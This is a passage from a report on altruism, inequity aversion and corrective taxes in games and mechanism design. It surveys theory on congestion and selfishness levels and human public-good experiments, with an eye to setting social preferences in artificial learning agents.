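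The residual tax also requires the planner to know *w*. A uniform tax of 7 is right for owners with a *w* of 0.5, but a selfish firm that earns 10 from the batch would pay it and still cause 14 of damage. If the planner sets taxes individually, every owner has a reason to claim that its agent is altruistic. The formula also treats *w* as fixed, but payments can reduce people's willingness to cooperate.

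With inequity aversion, the correct tax depends on who is ahead. A player with β = 0.4 who is ahead of the one other player acts as if *w* were 2/3, so the residual tax is a third of the harm. A player with α = 0.6 who is behind puts a weight of 1.6 on his own payoff and −0.6 on the other's, so *w* is −0.375 and the tax must be 1.375 times the harm. Group size also matters if the designer averages the others' rewards instead of summing them. An agent that puts a total weight of 1 on the average reward of 1,000 others counts a thousandth of any harm it does, so the tax has to cover the remaining 99.9%.

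### How much altruism a game needs

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) asked how much concern for the group a game requires. They add *m* times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest *m* at which some social optimum is also an equilibrium. Each player then counts her own payoff 1 + *m* times and everyone else's *m* times, so the level corresponds to an altruism weight of *w* = *m*/(1 + *m*).

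At a social optimum, a player may still be able to gain by changing their own action. Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of such a change as the player's gain divided by the fall in the group's total. The player has no reason to make the change if *m* is at least as large as its appeal factor, so the level is the largest appeal factor at that optimum. If there are several optima, the level is taken from the one whose largest appeal factor is smallest. This gives a level of 2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 for the four-player public-good game.

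| Game | Gain from defecting | Fall in group's total | Selfishness level | Equivalent *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Public good, 4 players, 0.4 per token to each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Public good, 10 players, 0.4 per token to each | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| Public good, 10 players, 0.16 per token to each | 0.84 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 7/12 |
| Escape Room, 2 agents, as a single choice | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1/11 |

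A larger group needs more altruism if a fixed return is divided among more people. Escape Room with two agents needs very little, because one agent gives up 1 so that the other can earn 10. The game is therefore an easy test of the incentives an altruistic reward creates, though the agents still have to learn which of them should pull the lever.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, so no *w* below 1 makes the exact optimum an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer's examples include the tragedy of the commons and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Players in these games can adjust their actions by tiny amounts. At the optimum, a slight increase in one player's use benefits her and barely harms the group, and the ratio of her gain to the group's loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller.

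Even when the level is infinite, players who care partly about each other can come close to the best total. Suppose two herders put *s₁* and *s₂* animals on a pasture, in some convenient unit, and each earns *sᵢ*(1 − *s₁* − *s₂*). Their combined earnings are at most 0.25. If each gives the other's earnings a weight of *w* relative to their own, both choose *s* = 1/(3 + *w*). They then earn 89% of the maximum if they are selfish (*w* = 0), 98% at *w* = 0.5 and 99.9% at *w* = 0.9. The 98% would be close enough for someone who wants to replace a tax.

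A more serious limitation is that the measure guarantees an optimal equilibrium but doesn't rule out bad ones, such as the one in which three Escape Room agents all stay put. It also assumes that everyone has the same weight. A related measure, which researchers have used in simulations, is the smallest share of their rewards that agents must transfer to one another.

### Altruism in traffic

Congestion games show what happens when only some agents are altruistic. In these games, drivers choose routes, and roads can get slower as more drivers use them. Suppose drivers can take a slow road that always takes 60 minutes or a fast road that takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the fast road because it never takes longer than the slow one, so everyone travels for 60 minutes. If half of them took the slow road, the average would be 45 minutes.

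Economists call the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum the price of anarchy. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3, which is also the highest possible value for any network in which delays rise linearly and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. A full altruist counts both her own travel time and the delay she causes others. On the fast road the two are equal, so she counts 120*x* minutes and prefers the slow road if more than half of the drivers use the fast one. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, notes that a toll equal to the delay a driver causes gives her the same incentives. If all drivers are full altruists, or all pay the toll, every equilibrium is optimal on every network.

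On these two roads, even a few altruists help. If a quarter of drivers are altruists, they take the slow road and the average travel time falls to just under 49 minutes. If half are, the average reaches the optimum. But the altruists then travel for 60 minutes and the selfish drivers for 30. Only the altruists give up the faster road, which is a handicap if the two types have to compete. Research that began with Po-An Chen and David Kempe in 2008 found that altruism never increases congestion on parallel roads that are open to everybody. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) cites a similar guarantee for a wider class of networks with linear delays. These networks are made of parts joined in series, and within each part every route has at least one road of its own.

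The guarantee fails if the two types can't use the same roads. Brown's worst cases have three parallel roads, and the following example works in the same way. Half of the traffic is self-driving cars and half is commuters. Both can use a bridge, which takes 120*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of all traffic that uses it. Commuters can also use a tunnel that takes 60 minutes, and the cars can use a detour that takes 114 minutes. If everyone is selfish, all the cars take the bridge, all the commuters take the tunnel, and every journey takes 60 minutes.

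Now suppose the designers make the cars fully altruistic. A car on the bridge counts its own 60 minutes and the 60 minutes of delay it causes, 120 in total, so it takes the 114-minute detour instead. Commuters then switch from the tunnel to the bridge until the bridge takes 60 minutes again. The cars now need 114 minutes and the commuters still need 60, so nobody's journey is shorter and the average has risen to 87. If the commuters were altruistic too, the average would be just under 60.

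Brown proved how bad this can get on networks built by joining roads in series and in parallel. If delays grow with the *p*-th power of traffic and a share *r* of drivers is selfish, total travel time can reach 1 + *pr* times the all-selfish level for *r* up to one half, and 1 + *p*(1 − *r*) times for larger *r*. The worst case is an even split, where total travel time with linear delays can reach 1.5 times the all-selfish level. Adding altruists to a selfish population can therefore do more damage than the selfishness did. The result applies equally to tolls that some drivers ignore, so a tax has the advantage here only if it covers everyone.

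### When altruists hold on to a bad arrangement

In another kind of congestion game, each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably, as when a few companies share a computer network. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) showed that the worst equilibrium in these games can get worse as *w* rises, even if everyone has the same *w*. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) restated the bound on that equilibrium's cost as (5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*) times the lowest possible cost, and added bounds for other games. The table gives the worst or best equilibrium cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost. For games in which players seek a benefit, it gives the best possible benefit as a multiple of the benefit in equilibrium.

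| Game and equilibrium | Bound | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst | (5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, best | at most 2/(1 + *w*) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Choosing one of several machines, worst | 4/(3 + *w*) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Sharing costs among 10 players, worst | 10/(1 − *w*) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Sharing costs among 10 players, best | at most 2.93 − 1.93*w* | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
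| Choosing sites for facilities, worst | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Altruism improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium wherever the table gives one, but it can make the worst equilibrium far more costly. Chen and colleagues show why with a cost-sharing example. Ten players with *w* = 0.5 all use a facility that costs 20 in total, although another one would serve them all for 1. A player who switches alone pays 1 instead of 2, but the other nine then pay 20 between them instead of 18. She counts half of that extra 2 against her own saving of 1, so she has no reason to switch. A selfish player would switch, but the altruists stay, even though they would all be better off if they moved together.

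Chen and colleagues' bounds for linear congestion, cost sharing and facilities also apply to the average cost or benefit of agents that learn without regret, meaning that each does about as well in the long run as it would have done with its best single action. But their encouraging result for choosing machines holds only if the players settle on definite choices. If they randomise, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism.

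Partial altruism can also prevent agents from settling into an equilibrium. Selfish players in an ordinary congestion game always have an equilibrium in which no one randomizes, and they reach one if they take turns improving their own position. Hoefer and Skopalik showed in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that a population with altruists often has no such equilibrium, although players still converge to one if delays rise linearly.

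Payments among the players can backfire too. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe a game of Chicken in which the best outcome has one driver swerve, for a payoff of 1, while the other goes straight and gets 2. The first driver can promise to pay the other 20 if this outcome occurs. That makes swerving so expensive for her that she is certain to go straight, so the other has to swerve, and she gets 2 while he gets nothing. Geffner and colleagues prove that players can avoid this problem in nearly all games if they commit to payments in small steps and any of them can stop the process.

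### Why markets can leave altruism without effect

In a large market, altruistic people can behave exactly like selfish ones. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg et al., 2011) establishes this for people who take prices as given and whose ranking of bundles for their own consumption doesn't depend on what others consume. However much such a person cares about others, her purchases don't change what they have. In the altruism formula, *w* then multiplies a quantity she can't affect, so she buys what a selfish person with the same tastes would buy. If her purchase did raise the price slightly, other buyers' loss would be sellers' gain, and the two would cancel out for someone who cares equally about both groups. Fehr and Schmidt's market game, in which inequity-averse bidders compete as if they were selfish, has a similar explanation.

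The theorem doesn't cover harm that reaches people other than through prices, such as smoke from burning petrol. An altruist who counts the harm to every victim will drive less, however many victims there are.

Social preferences can create a new reason for taxes. Suppose 100 rich people each value a dollar in the hands of the poor at 10 cents of their own money and don't care about one another's wealth. None gives anything, because giving a dollar is worth only 10 cents to the giver. If a government took a dollar from each and gave the 100 dollars to the poor, each rich person would lose a dollar and gain a benefit she values at 10 dollars. Each gift has a positive externality because it also benefits the other rich people who care about the poor. The market outcome in the theorem can therefore be wasteful by the participants' own standards, even though it is efficient if we count only what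 each person consumes.

### Designing rules for agents with social preferences

So far the rules of the game and everyone's payoffs have been known. In mechanism design, a planner chooses the rules without knowing what the participants want and must get them to reveal it. The usual solutions rely on payments and assume that participants are selfish, so they can fail when participants also care about what others get. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and selfish bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. But suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to another, and the second bidder knows both values and dislikes ending up with less than the first. By bidding 9 instead of 6, he still loses the auction but cuts the winner's gain from 4 to 1.

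*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) describes most earlier results on social preferences in mechanism design as positive. Serkan Kucuksenel (2012) found that provision of a public good tends to move towards its efficient level as altruism rises. This is consistent with the residual subsidy, since the planner has to add less when participants value one another's gains more.

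In Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer's (2016) model of reciprocity, which is based on Rabin's, a planner can achieve efficient outcomes if everyone knows how much weight the participants put on kindness. A player's kindness depends on the options they turned down, so the planner can make the intended choice look kind by adding options that nobody will use. This gives the planner a tool other than money, but it works only if the planner knows the participants' weights. A company may know how much weight its own agents put on kindness, but it doesn't know this about a rival's agents.

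In 2017, Bierbrauer, Axel Ockenfels and two other colleagues studied planners who don't know the participants' social preferences. They design the rules so that no participant can change the others' payoffs by departing from the intended behaviour. Concern for others then doesn't affect a participant's choice. An altruist can only raise her own payoff, and so can an inequity-averse player, who still prefers more for himself as long as β is below 1. Such rules are safe with many kinds of agents, but they make social preferences irrelevant and don't reduce the need for payments.

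Maria Kozlovskaya and Antonio Nicolò (2019) combined reciprocity with a pivot mechanism, so the preference supplements payment rather than replacing it. In a pivot mechanism, a participant whose report changes the group's decision pays for the loss this causes the others, which amounts to a Pigouvian tax on reports. They showed that when participants are reciprocal and the mechanism is sequential, a planner can provide a public good efficiently and no participant gains by misreporting.

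Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, uses no payments. A planner wants to give a single good to the agent who values it most. Each agent knows its own valuation and those of its neighbours in a network. When another agent receives the good, each agent gets a benefit equal to the recipient's valuation multiplied by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which can represent altruism. Partial altruism isn't enough to make agents honest. An agent with *w* = 0.5 that values the good at 0.6 gets only 0.4 if the good goes to someone who values it at 0.8, so it would rather claim the good for itself.

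Makihara proves that the planner can guarantee the right outcome, whatever the agents believe about one another, if and only if at least two agents know everybody's valuation. The planner compares the reports of these two and withholds part of the good if they disagree, so the threat of waste replaces a fine. One fully informed agent is enough if the planner can assume that agents avoid actions that never help them and sometimes hurt them. If the planner wants to maximise total welfare, and agents care more about some recipients than others, every agent has to know every valuation. So altruism can remove the need for money in this problem, but only if the agents know a good deal about each other.

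### An impossibility theorem for strategic altruists

Savva and colleagues' result is negative, but it concerns a rule of play rather than a utility function. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her own payoff by changing only her own action. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players can't raise her payoff by changing their actions, even if they all change together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always gives the other player more, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium.

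The theorem asks what a planner can achieve with agents who play in this way. It makes four assumptions:

- the number of possible outcomes is finite, and the agents may rank them in any strict order;
- the agents know one another's rankings, but the planner doesn't;
- the equilibria of the planner's mechanism must produce all the outcomes that the planner considers desirable and no others;
- the planner never considers an outcome desirable if everyone prefers some other outcome to it.

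Under these conditions, the planner's rule must be a dictatorship that always selects one particular agent's favourite outcome. Under Nash equilibrium, the same is true for two agents, as Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved in 1978, but not for three or more.

A simple rule shows the source of the difficulty. Agent 1 appoints one of the other two agents as king, and the king chooses the outcome. Suppose agent 2 likes *a* best and agent 3 likes *b* best, so the rule should allow both outcomes. Suppose also that agent 1 ranks *b* last and agent 3 ranks *a* last. For *b* to be a Berge equilibrium outcome, agent 1 must send a message after which the others can't give her anything better than *b*. Since she prefers every other outcome to *b*, that message must lead to *b* whatever the others do. For the same reason, *a* can be an equilibrium outcome only if agent 3 has a message that always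 leads to *a*. If both agents sent these messages, the outcome would have to be both *a* and *b*. No mechanism can therefore implement the rule in Berge equilibrium, although the rule can be implemented with selfish players.

The theorem barely applies to the preferences in this report's models of altruism and inequity aversion. An agent with such a preference still chooses its own action to get what it wants, so Nash equilibrium remains the right concept. Its concern for others affects only how it ranks outcomes, and the theory of Nash equilibrium already allows any ranking. A planner with three or more altruistic agents can therefore still use the king-maker rule. The meaning of efficiency does change, because the planner now judges outcomes by rankings that already include the agents' concern for one another. If every agent has a *w* of 1, they all rank outcomes by the same total, so they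 have no conflict for a dictator to settle.

The assumption that any ranking is possible also excludes most settings with payments, where everyone prefers more money to less. Savva and colleagues show that the impossibility can disappear when preferences are more restricted. If agents are to be matched in pairs and all of them rank staying single last, a planner can implement the stable matchings in Berge equilibrium. The theorem should mainly worry a designer who wants agents to ignore their own interests and serve only one another's, which is much more extreme than a moderate *w*.

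## Experiments with people

The laboratory games that inspired the formulas for inequity aversion and reciprocity also show how common these preferences are among people and how much cooperation they sustain when nobody is paid to cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from the public-good game.

### Giving with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report the punishment experiment that Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain. At the University of Zurich, 112 students played anonymously in groups of four, with a return of 0.4 per token. Each student received 20 tokens per round and played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Forty stayed in the same group throughout, while the computer reshuffled the other 72 after every round.

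In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member had given and could then assign one another points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The table shows the students' average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Punishment | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
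| Reshuffled | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. When the rounds with punishment came second, giving jumped before anyone had punished, so the threat alone was enough to raise it, as Fehr and Schmidt's model of enforcers predicts. The reshuffled groups did less well, and their gifts were spread across the whole range even in the last round.

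Students punished others in proportion to how far their contributions fell below the group's average. In the fixed groups, somebody who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points, which cost him about two-thirds of his earnings. Members of fixed groups who were punished after holding something back gave more in the next round in 89% of cases. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) add that free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and that these emotions grew with the shortfall. Two years after the published paper, the same economists ran a version in which no two people met twice, so punishers could not benefit later from punishing. Cooperation still flourished with punishment and broke down without it.

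Punishment destroys earnings, however, and the groups at first earned less with it than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, earnings were about 20% higher with punishment in fixed groups and 10% higher in reshuffled ones.

A much larger experiment suggests that punishment raises giving more reliably than it raises earnings. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), 7,100 people played online under 360 sets of conditions. Groups ranged from 2 to 20 people and games from 1 to 30 rounds, and the experimenters also varied the price of punishment, the return on gifts, whether players could chat and several other features. They compared versions that differed only in whether they allowed punishment.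 Their measure of earnings is 0 if nobody gives and 1 if everybody gives everything.

In the first wave, punishment raised average giving from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered the earnings measure from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave tested 20 new pairs of conditions, with 8 to 12 groups in each condition. The measure fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that chance could explain. The effect varied widely between settings. Punishment cut the measure from 0.72 to 0.40 in one and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect, but most features mattered in combination. A designer therefore can't infer from the Zurich results that giving agents a fining beam will leave the group better off.

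### Why giving declines

Without punishment, giving usually falls from round to round. Fehr and Schmidt surveyed 12 such experiments and found that people gave 40% to 60% of their tokens in the first rounds, but that 73% of 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. One explanation is that people start out confused and learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Another is that many people want to cooperate only if others do, and give less after they meet free riders.

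Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated preferences from expectations by asking 44 students to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount that the other three members of their group might give. The table of one randomly chosen member of each group determined that member's actual gift, so a careless answer could cost a student money. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About a third gave nothing whatever the others did.

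Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, compared such tables with the same people's behaviour over repeated rounds. They traced the decline mainly to imperfect matching, meaning that many people want to give somewhat less than others do. If every member of a group starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives three-quarters of what the others gave in the previous round, each gives 7.5 tokens in the second round and 0.75 in the tenth, although nobody is selfish.

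Exact matching would stop this decline only if everyone matched. If one member of a group of four always gives nothing, each of the other three sees the rest of the group give, on average, a third less than they do. Starting from 10, they too give less than 1 token by the tenth round. An artificial agent that copies the average behaviour of its group would have the same weakness, whatever motive its designer intended.

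### Punishing the generous

Players sometimes also punish the people who give most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member. The endowment and the return on gifts were the same as in the Zurich experiment. The table shows average gifts in six of the cities.

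| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment clearly or probably increased cooperation in 11 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Participants punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in every city. The cities differed more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher did. Participants spent least on it in Boston and most in Muscat. People gave less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

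Revenge seems to be one of the main reasons people punish generous members. Players punished in one round were more likely to punish generous members in the next, perhaps because they guessed, often correctly, that those members had punished them. This antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions complement formal enforcement and don't replace it. If they are right, peer punishment is least reliable where a substitute for taxes would be most useful. The evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it can't establish that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment.

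Expectations may also account for some differences between societies. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (2023), people in Morocco and Turkey cooperated less than people in Britain and the United States. They had similar preferences and punished similarly, but they expected less cooperation from one another. Each group played only once, so nobody could have been retaliating for an earlier round.

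People who punish others do not necessarily cooperate themselves. *Punishment*, a review of the many uses of punishment, describes a one-shot public-good game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators did. Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers are supposed to both cooperate and punish. A designer can build an agent with both traits, even though they may not occur together in people.

### How much people mind inequality

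Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α, the aversion to being behind, and β, the aversion to being ahead, that fitted the results of ultimatum games. They assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. They also assumed that 30% have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. The averages are therefore 0.85 for α and about 0.32 for β.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles and gave more weight to the more precise ones. They estimated average α at 0.467, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and average β at 0.331, with a 95% range of 0.266 to 0.396. They found no compelling evidence that journals or researchers had suppressed unfavourable results, and both averages remained well above zero after they corrected for that possibility.

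| Source of the estimate | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's experiment | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, corrected for publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The average β is below the 0.4 needed for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the 0.6 needed in the four-player public-good game. In a two-person setting, someone with a β of 0.33 who is ahead weighs the other person's money about half as much as his own, so a corrective tax would still have to cover the other half of the harm he does. Someone with an α of 0.47 who is behind gains from the other person's loss, so the tax would have to be about 1.3 times the harm. On these estimates, typical human preferences could reduce a payment but not replace it, and they would reduce it only for people who are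 better off than those they affect.

The estimates vary widely around their averages. About 40% of the estimates of α are zero or negative, and a negative α means that a person who is behind still likes to see the other do well. Experiments based on strategic games give higher values of α than those in which one person simply chooses between allocations, as we would expect if some of the measured envy is really a response to unkind intentions. Participants from Southern Europe were more averse to being ahead than those from Northern Europe or the United States.

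*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) sorted Swiss students by how they divided money and responded to kindness. About 40% were strong altruists, 50% were moderate altruists and 10% disliked having less than others. No separate selfish group emerged. This is hard to reconcile with the third of students who never gave anything in the public-good game, unless moderate altruists find giving too expensive in that game, as it is for anyone with an altruism weight below 0.5. In a review of laboratory and field evidence, Fehr concludes that purely self-interested people are a minority. There can still be enough of them to undermine cooperation, since a single free rider is usually enough to stop a small group of inequity-averse players from giving.

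### The dispute over fit

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued in 2010 that Fehr and Schmidt had claimed more for their model than the data supported. They mainly objected that ultimatum games leave much of the distribution of α and β undetermined, so Fehr and Schmidt could choose values that suited the games they went on to explain. For example, an enforcer in a public-good game with a return of 0.4 must have a β of at least 0.6. But a proposer who offers an equal split in the ultimatum game may simply fear a rejection, and even if he doesn't, his offer shows only that his β is at least 0.5. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had used a different distribution in later work on contracts.

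Fehr and Schmidt replied that they intended the original numbers to show that one plausible distribution could account for very different games, and that they later simplified it to keep the contract models manageable. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis reviewed four other studies in the same year. Nunnari and Pozzi report that the average α in those studies ran from 0.31 to 1.89 and the average β from −0.27 to 0.80, ranges wide enough that they could support either side.

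Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) tested the model more directly by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-good game. They estimated each person's α from the first game and β from the second, then checked whether these values predicted what that person did in the other two. The model predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well but individuals' behaviour less well, which is possible because errors about different people can cancel out in an average.

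Later estimates don't support two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. They required α to be at least as large as β, but Nunnari and Pozzi found that α was larger in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates. They also assumed that the two parameters were perfectly correlated when they estimated that about 61% of groups of four would contain enough enforcers, but across studies the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. If α and β had the same distributions but were independent, only about 24% of groups would contain enough enforcers, because few people would combine a high α with a high β.

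The model's linear form is another weakness. It predicts that a dictator will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and share equally if β is above 0.5, yet many give something in between. Similarly, when the other three members of a public-good group all give the same amount, the model predicts that a player will either match that amount or give nothing, yet some people give three-quarters as much.

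Most of this matters less to someone designing an agent than to an economist, because the formula doesn't have to describe any actual person and the designer can choose α and β independently. But the dispute weakens one common argument for using the formula, which is that human experiments have already shown that these preferences, in these proportions, are enough to produce cooperation.

### Kindness or confusion

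Much of the giving may also come from people who don't understand the game. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) had people play a public-good game with three computers whose contributions, they were told, were fixed in advance. Giving could not help anybody else, yet people gave about half as much as they did in groups of humans. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) found the same types of players, including conditional cooperators, when people played with computers. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to give more, and the standard test questions did not screen them out.

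Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, explains why it matters whether giving declines because people make errors or because conditional cooperators respond to others. If errors drive the decline, models in which people make mistakes are appropriate, but if conditional cooperation does, economists need a theory of social preferences. The difference also matters for policy, because confused givers will stop once they learn the rules, while conditional cooperators will continue if they can be sure that others will give too.

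Several findings are difficult to explain by confusion alone. The Zurich students paid to punish free riders even in the last round, when nobody could mistake punishment for a way to raise later earnings. In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover makes a single choice between two visible outcomes, and many people still cooperate when the first mover has cooperated. Behaviour in the laboratory also predicts behaviour outside it. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied groups of Ethiopian villagers who manage forests in common. Groups with more conditional cooperators, as measured in an experiment, had healthier forests and spent more time patrolling them.

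Both sides may be partly right. Houser and Kurzban's result leaves about half of the giving for social preferences to explain. The recent paper *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* lists both prosocial preferences and confusion as possible causes of one-shot cooperation. Experiments that estimate *w* or β from public-good gifts alone are therefore likely to overstate them.

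### When payments weaken preferences

The residual tax in the previous section rests on the assumption that a tax leaves people's concern for others unchanged. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from *A Fine Is a Price* by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), who observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed at its new level.

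Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine turned this into a service they could buy. Or they may have inferred from the small fine that lateness was not very serious. In either case, the increase in lateness doesn't prove that the fine was a mistake. If 10 shekels was enough to compensate the staff for waiting, and they received the money, parents who paid it may have been making an efficient choice. The experiment shows that a small charge can increase the behaviour it targets, but it didn't measure the social cost of that behaviour.

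The factory example shows how crowding out changes the tax. The owner with a *w* of 0.5 faced a residual tax of 7 on a batch that does 14 of damage. If being taxed makes her stop caring about the damage, she counts only the 7 that she pays, and she behaves exactly as she did before the tax. A tax of 5 would make her produce more. In general, if a charge *t* lowers the weight from *w* to *w′* on an action that does harm *h*, the charge backfires when

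t < (w − w′)h.

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found that crowding out was common, but that crowding in, where a payment strengthens people's concern for others, also occurred. They distinguish two forms of crowding out. In the categorical form, any payment, however small, reduces the concern by the same amount. The example above is categorical, and the remedy is to charge the full 14 or nothing. In the marginal form, the reduction grows with the payment. If every unit of tax removes 0.4 of the owner's concern, the tax has only 60% of its intended effect, and the planner must charge about 11.7 to add the missing 7.

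The review offers four explanations for these effects. A payment can reveal what the person who set it thinks of others, suggest that self-interest is acceptable in the situation, make people feel controlled, or change the preferences they acquire over time.

Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) isolated the first of these in a trust game. An investor could send up to 10 units to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The investor also stated how much he wanted back. In one version, he could announce that the trustee would lose 4 units if she returned less than that. Trustees returned about 41% of the tripled amount when no fine was available and about 30% when the investor threatened one. When the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, they returned about 48%.

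A reciprocator has a reason to reward the investor for leaving the fine unused, because giving up a threat looks kind, but an altruist with a constant *w* does not. The experiment therefore fits models based on intentions better than those based on payoffs. It also suggests that a payment scheme does the least damage when the people subject to it don't see it as a sign of distrust.

The motives of those who enforce a rule seem to matter in the same way. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports a first experiment with 950 people, in which a dictator could keep 20 dollars or split the money equally. Some dictators knew that a third person could take 5 or 10 dollars from them, and some also knew that this person would receive a bonus for doing so. The experimenters concluded that making punishment profitable destabilises cooperation. A dictator who expects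 to lose money whether or not he shares has little reason to share, so bad incentives may explain the result as much as a loss of goodwill.

Recent field evidence shows that crowding out is far from inevitable. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) offered a random group of people in Sweden about 24 dollars to get vaccinated, which also protects others. Most people were willing to take the vaccine without payment, but the offer still raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 72%. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Florian Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that the payment hadn't made people less willing to take later doses. They also told Americans about incentive programmes in their own states and detected no harm to their morals or trust.

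Taxes can also work alongside a norm. Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, and bag use fell by about 90%. The levy was tiny compared with most people's shopping bills, so it probably worked partly because of the message that using a bag was wrong. The Haifa centres gave no such message when they announced their fine.

### Agents whose preferences a designer sets

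Experimenters have to infer people's preferences, but the designer of an artificial learner with an intrinsic reward can set them in code. Uncertainty over whether β is 0.33 or 0.47 in people, or whether a gift reflects kindness or confusion, therefore doesn't help her choose a value. She can give every agent a β of 0.9 and an α of 0, a combination for which experiments with people are little guide.

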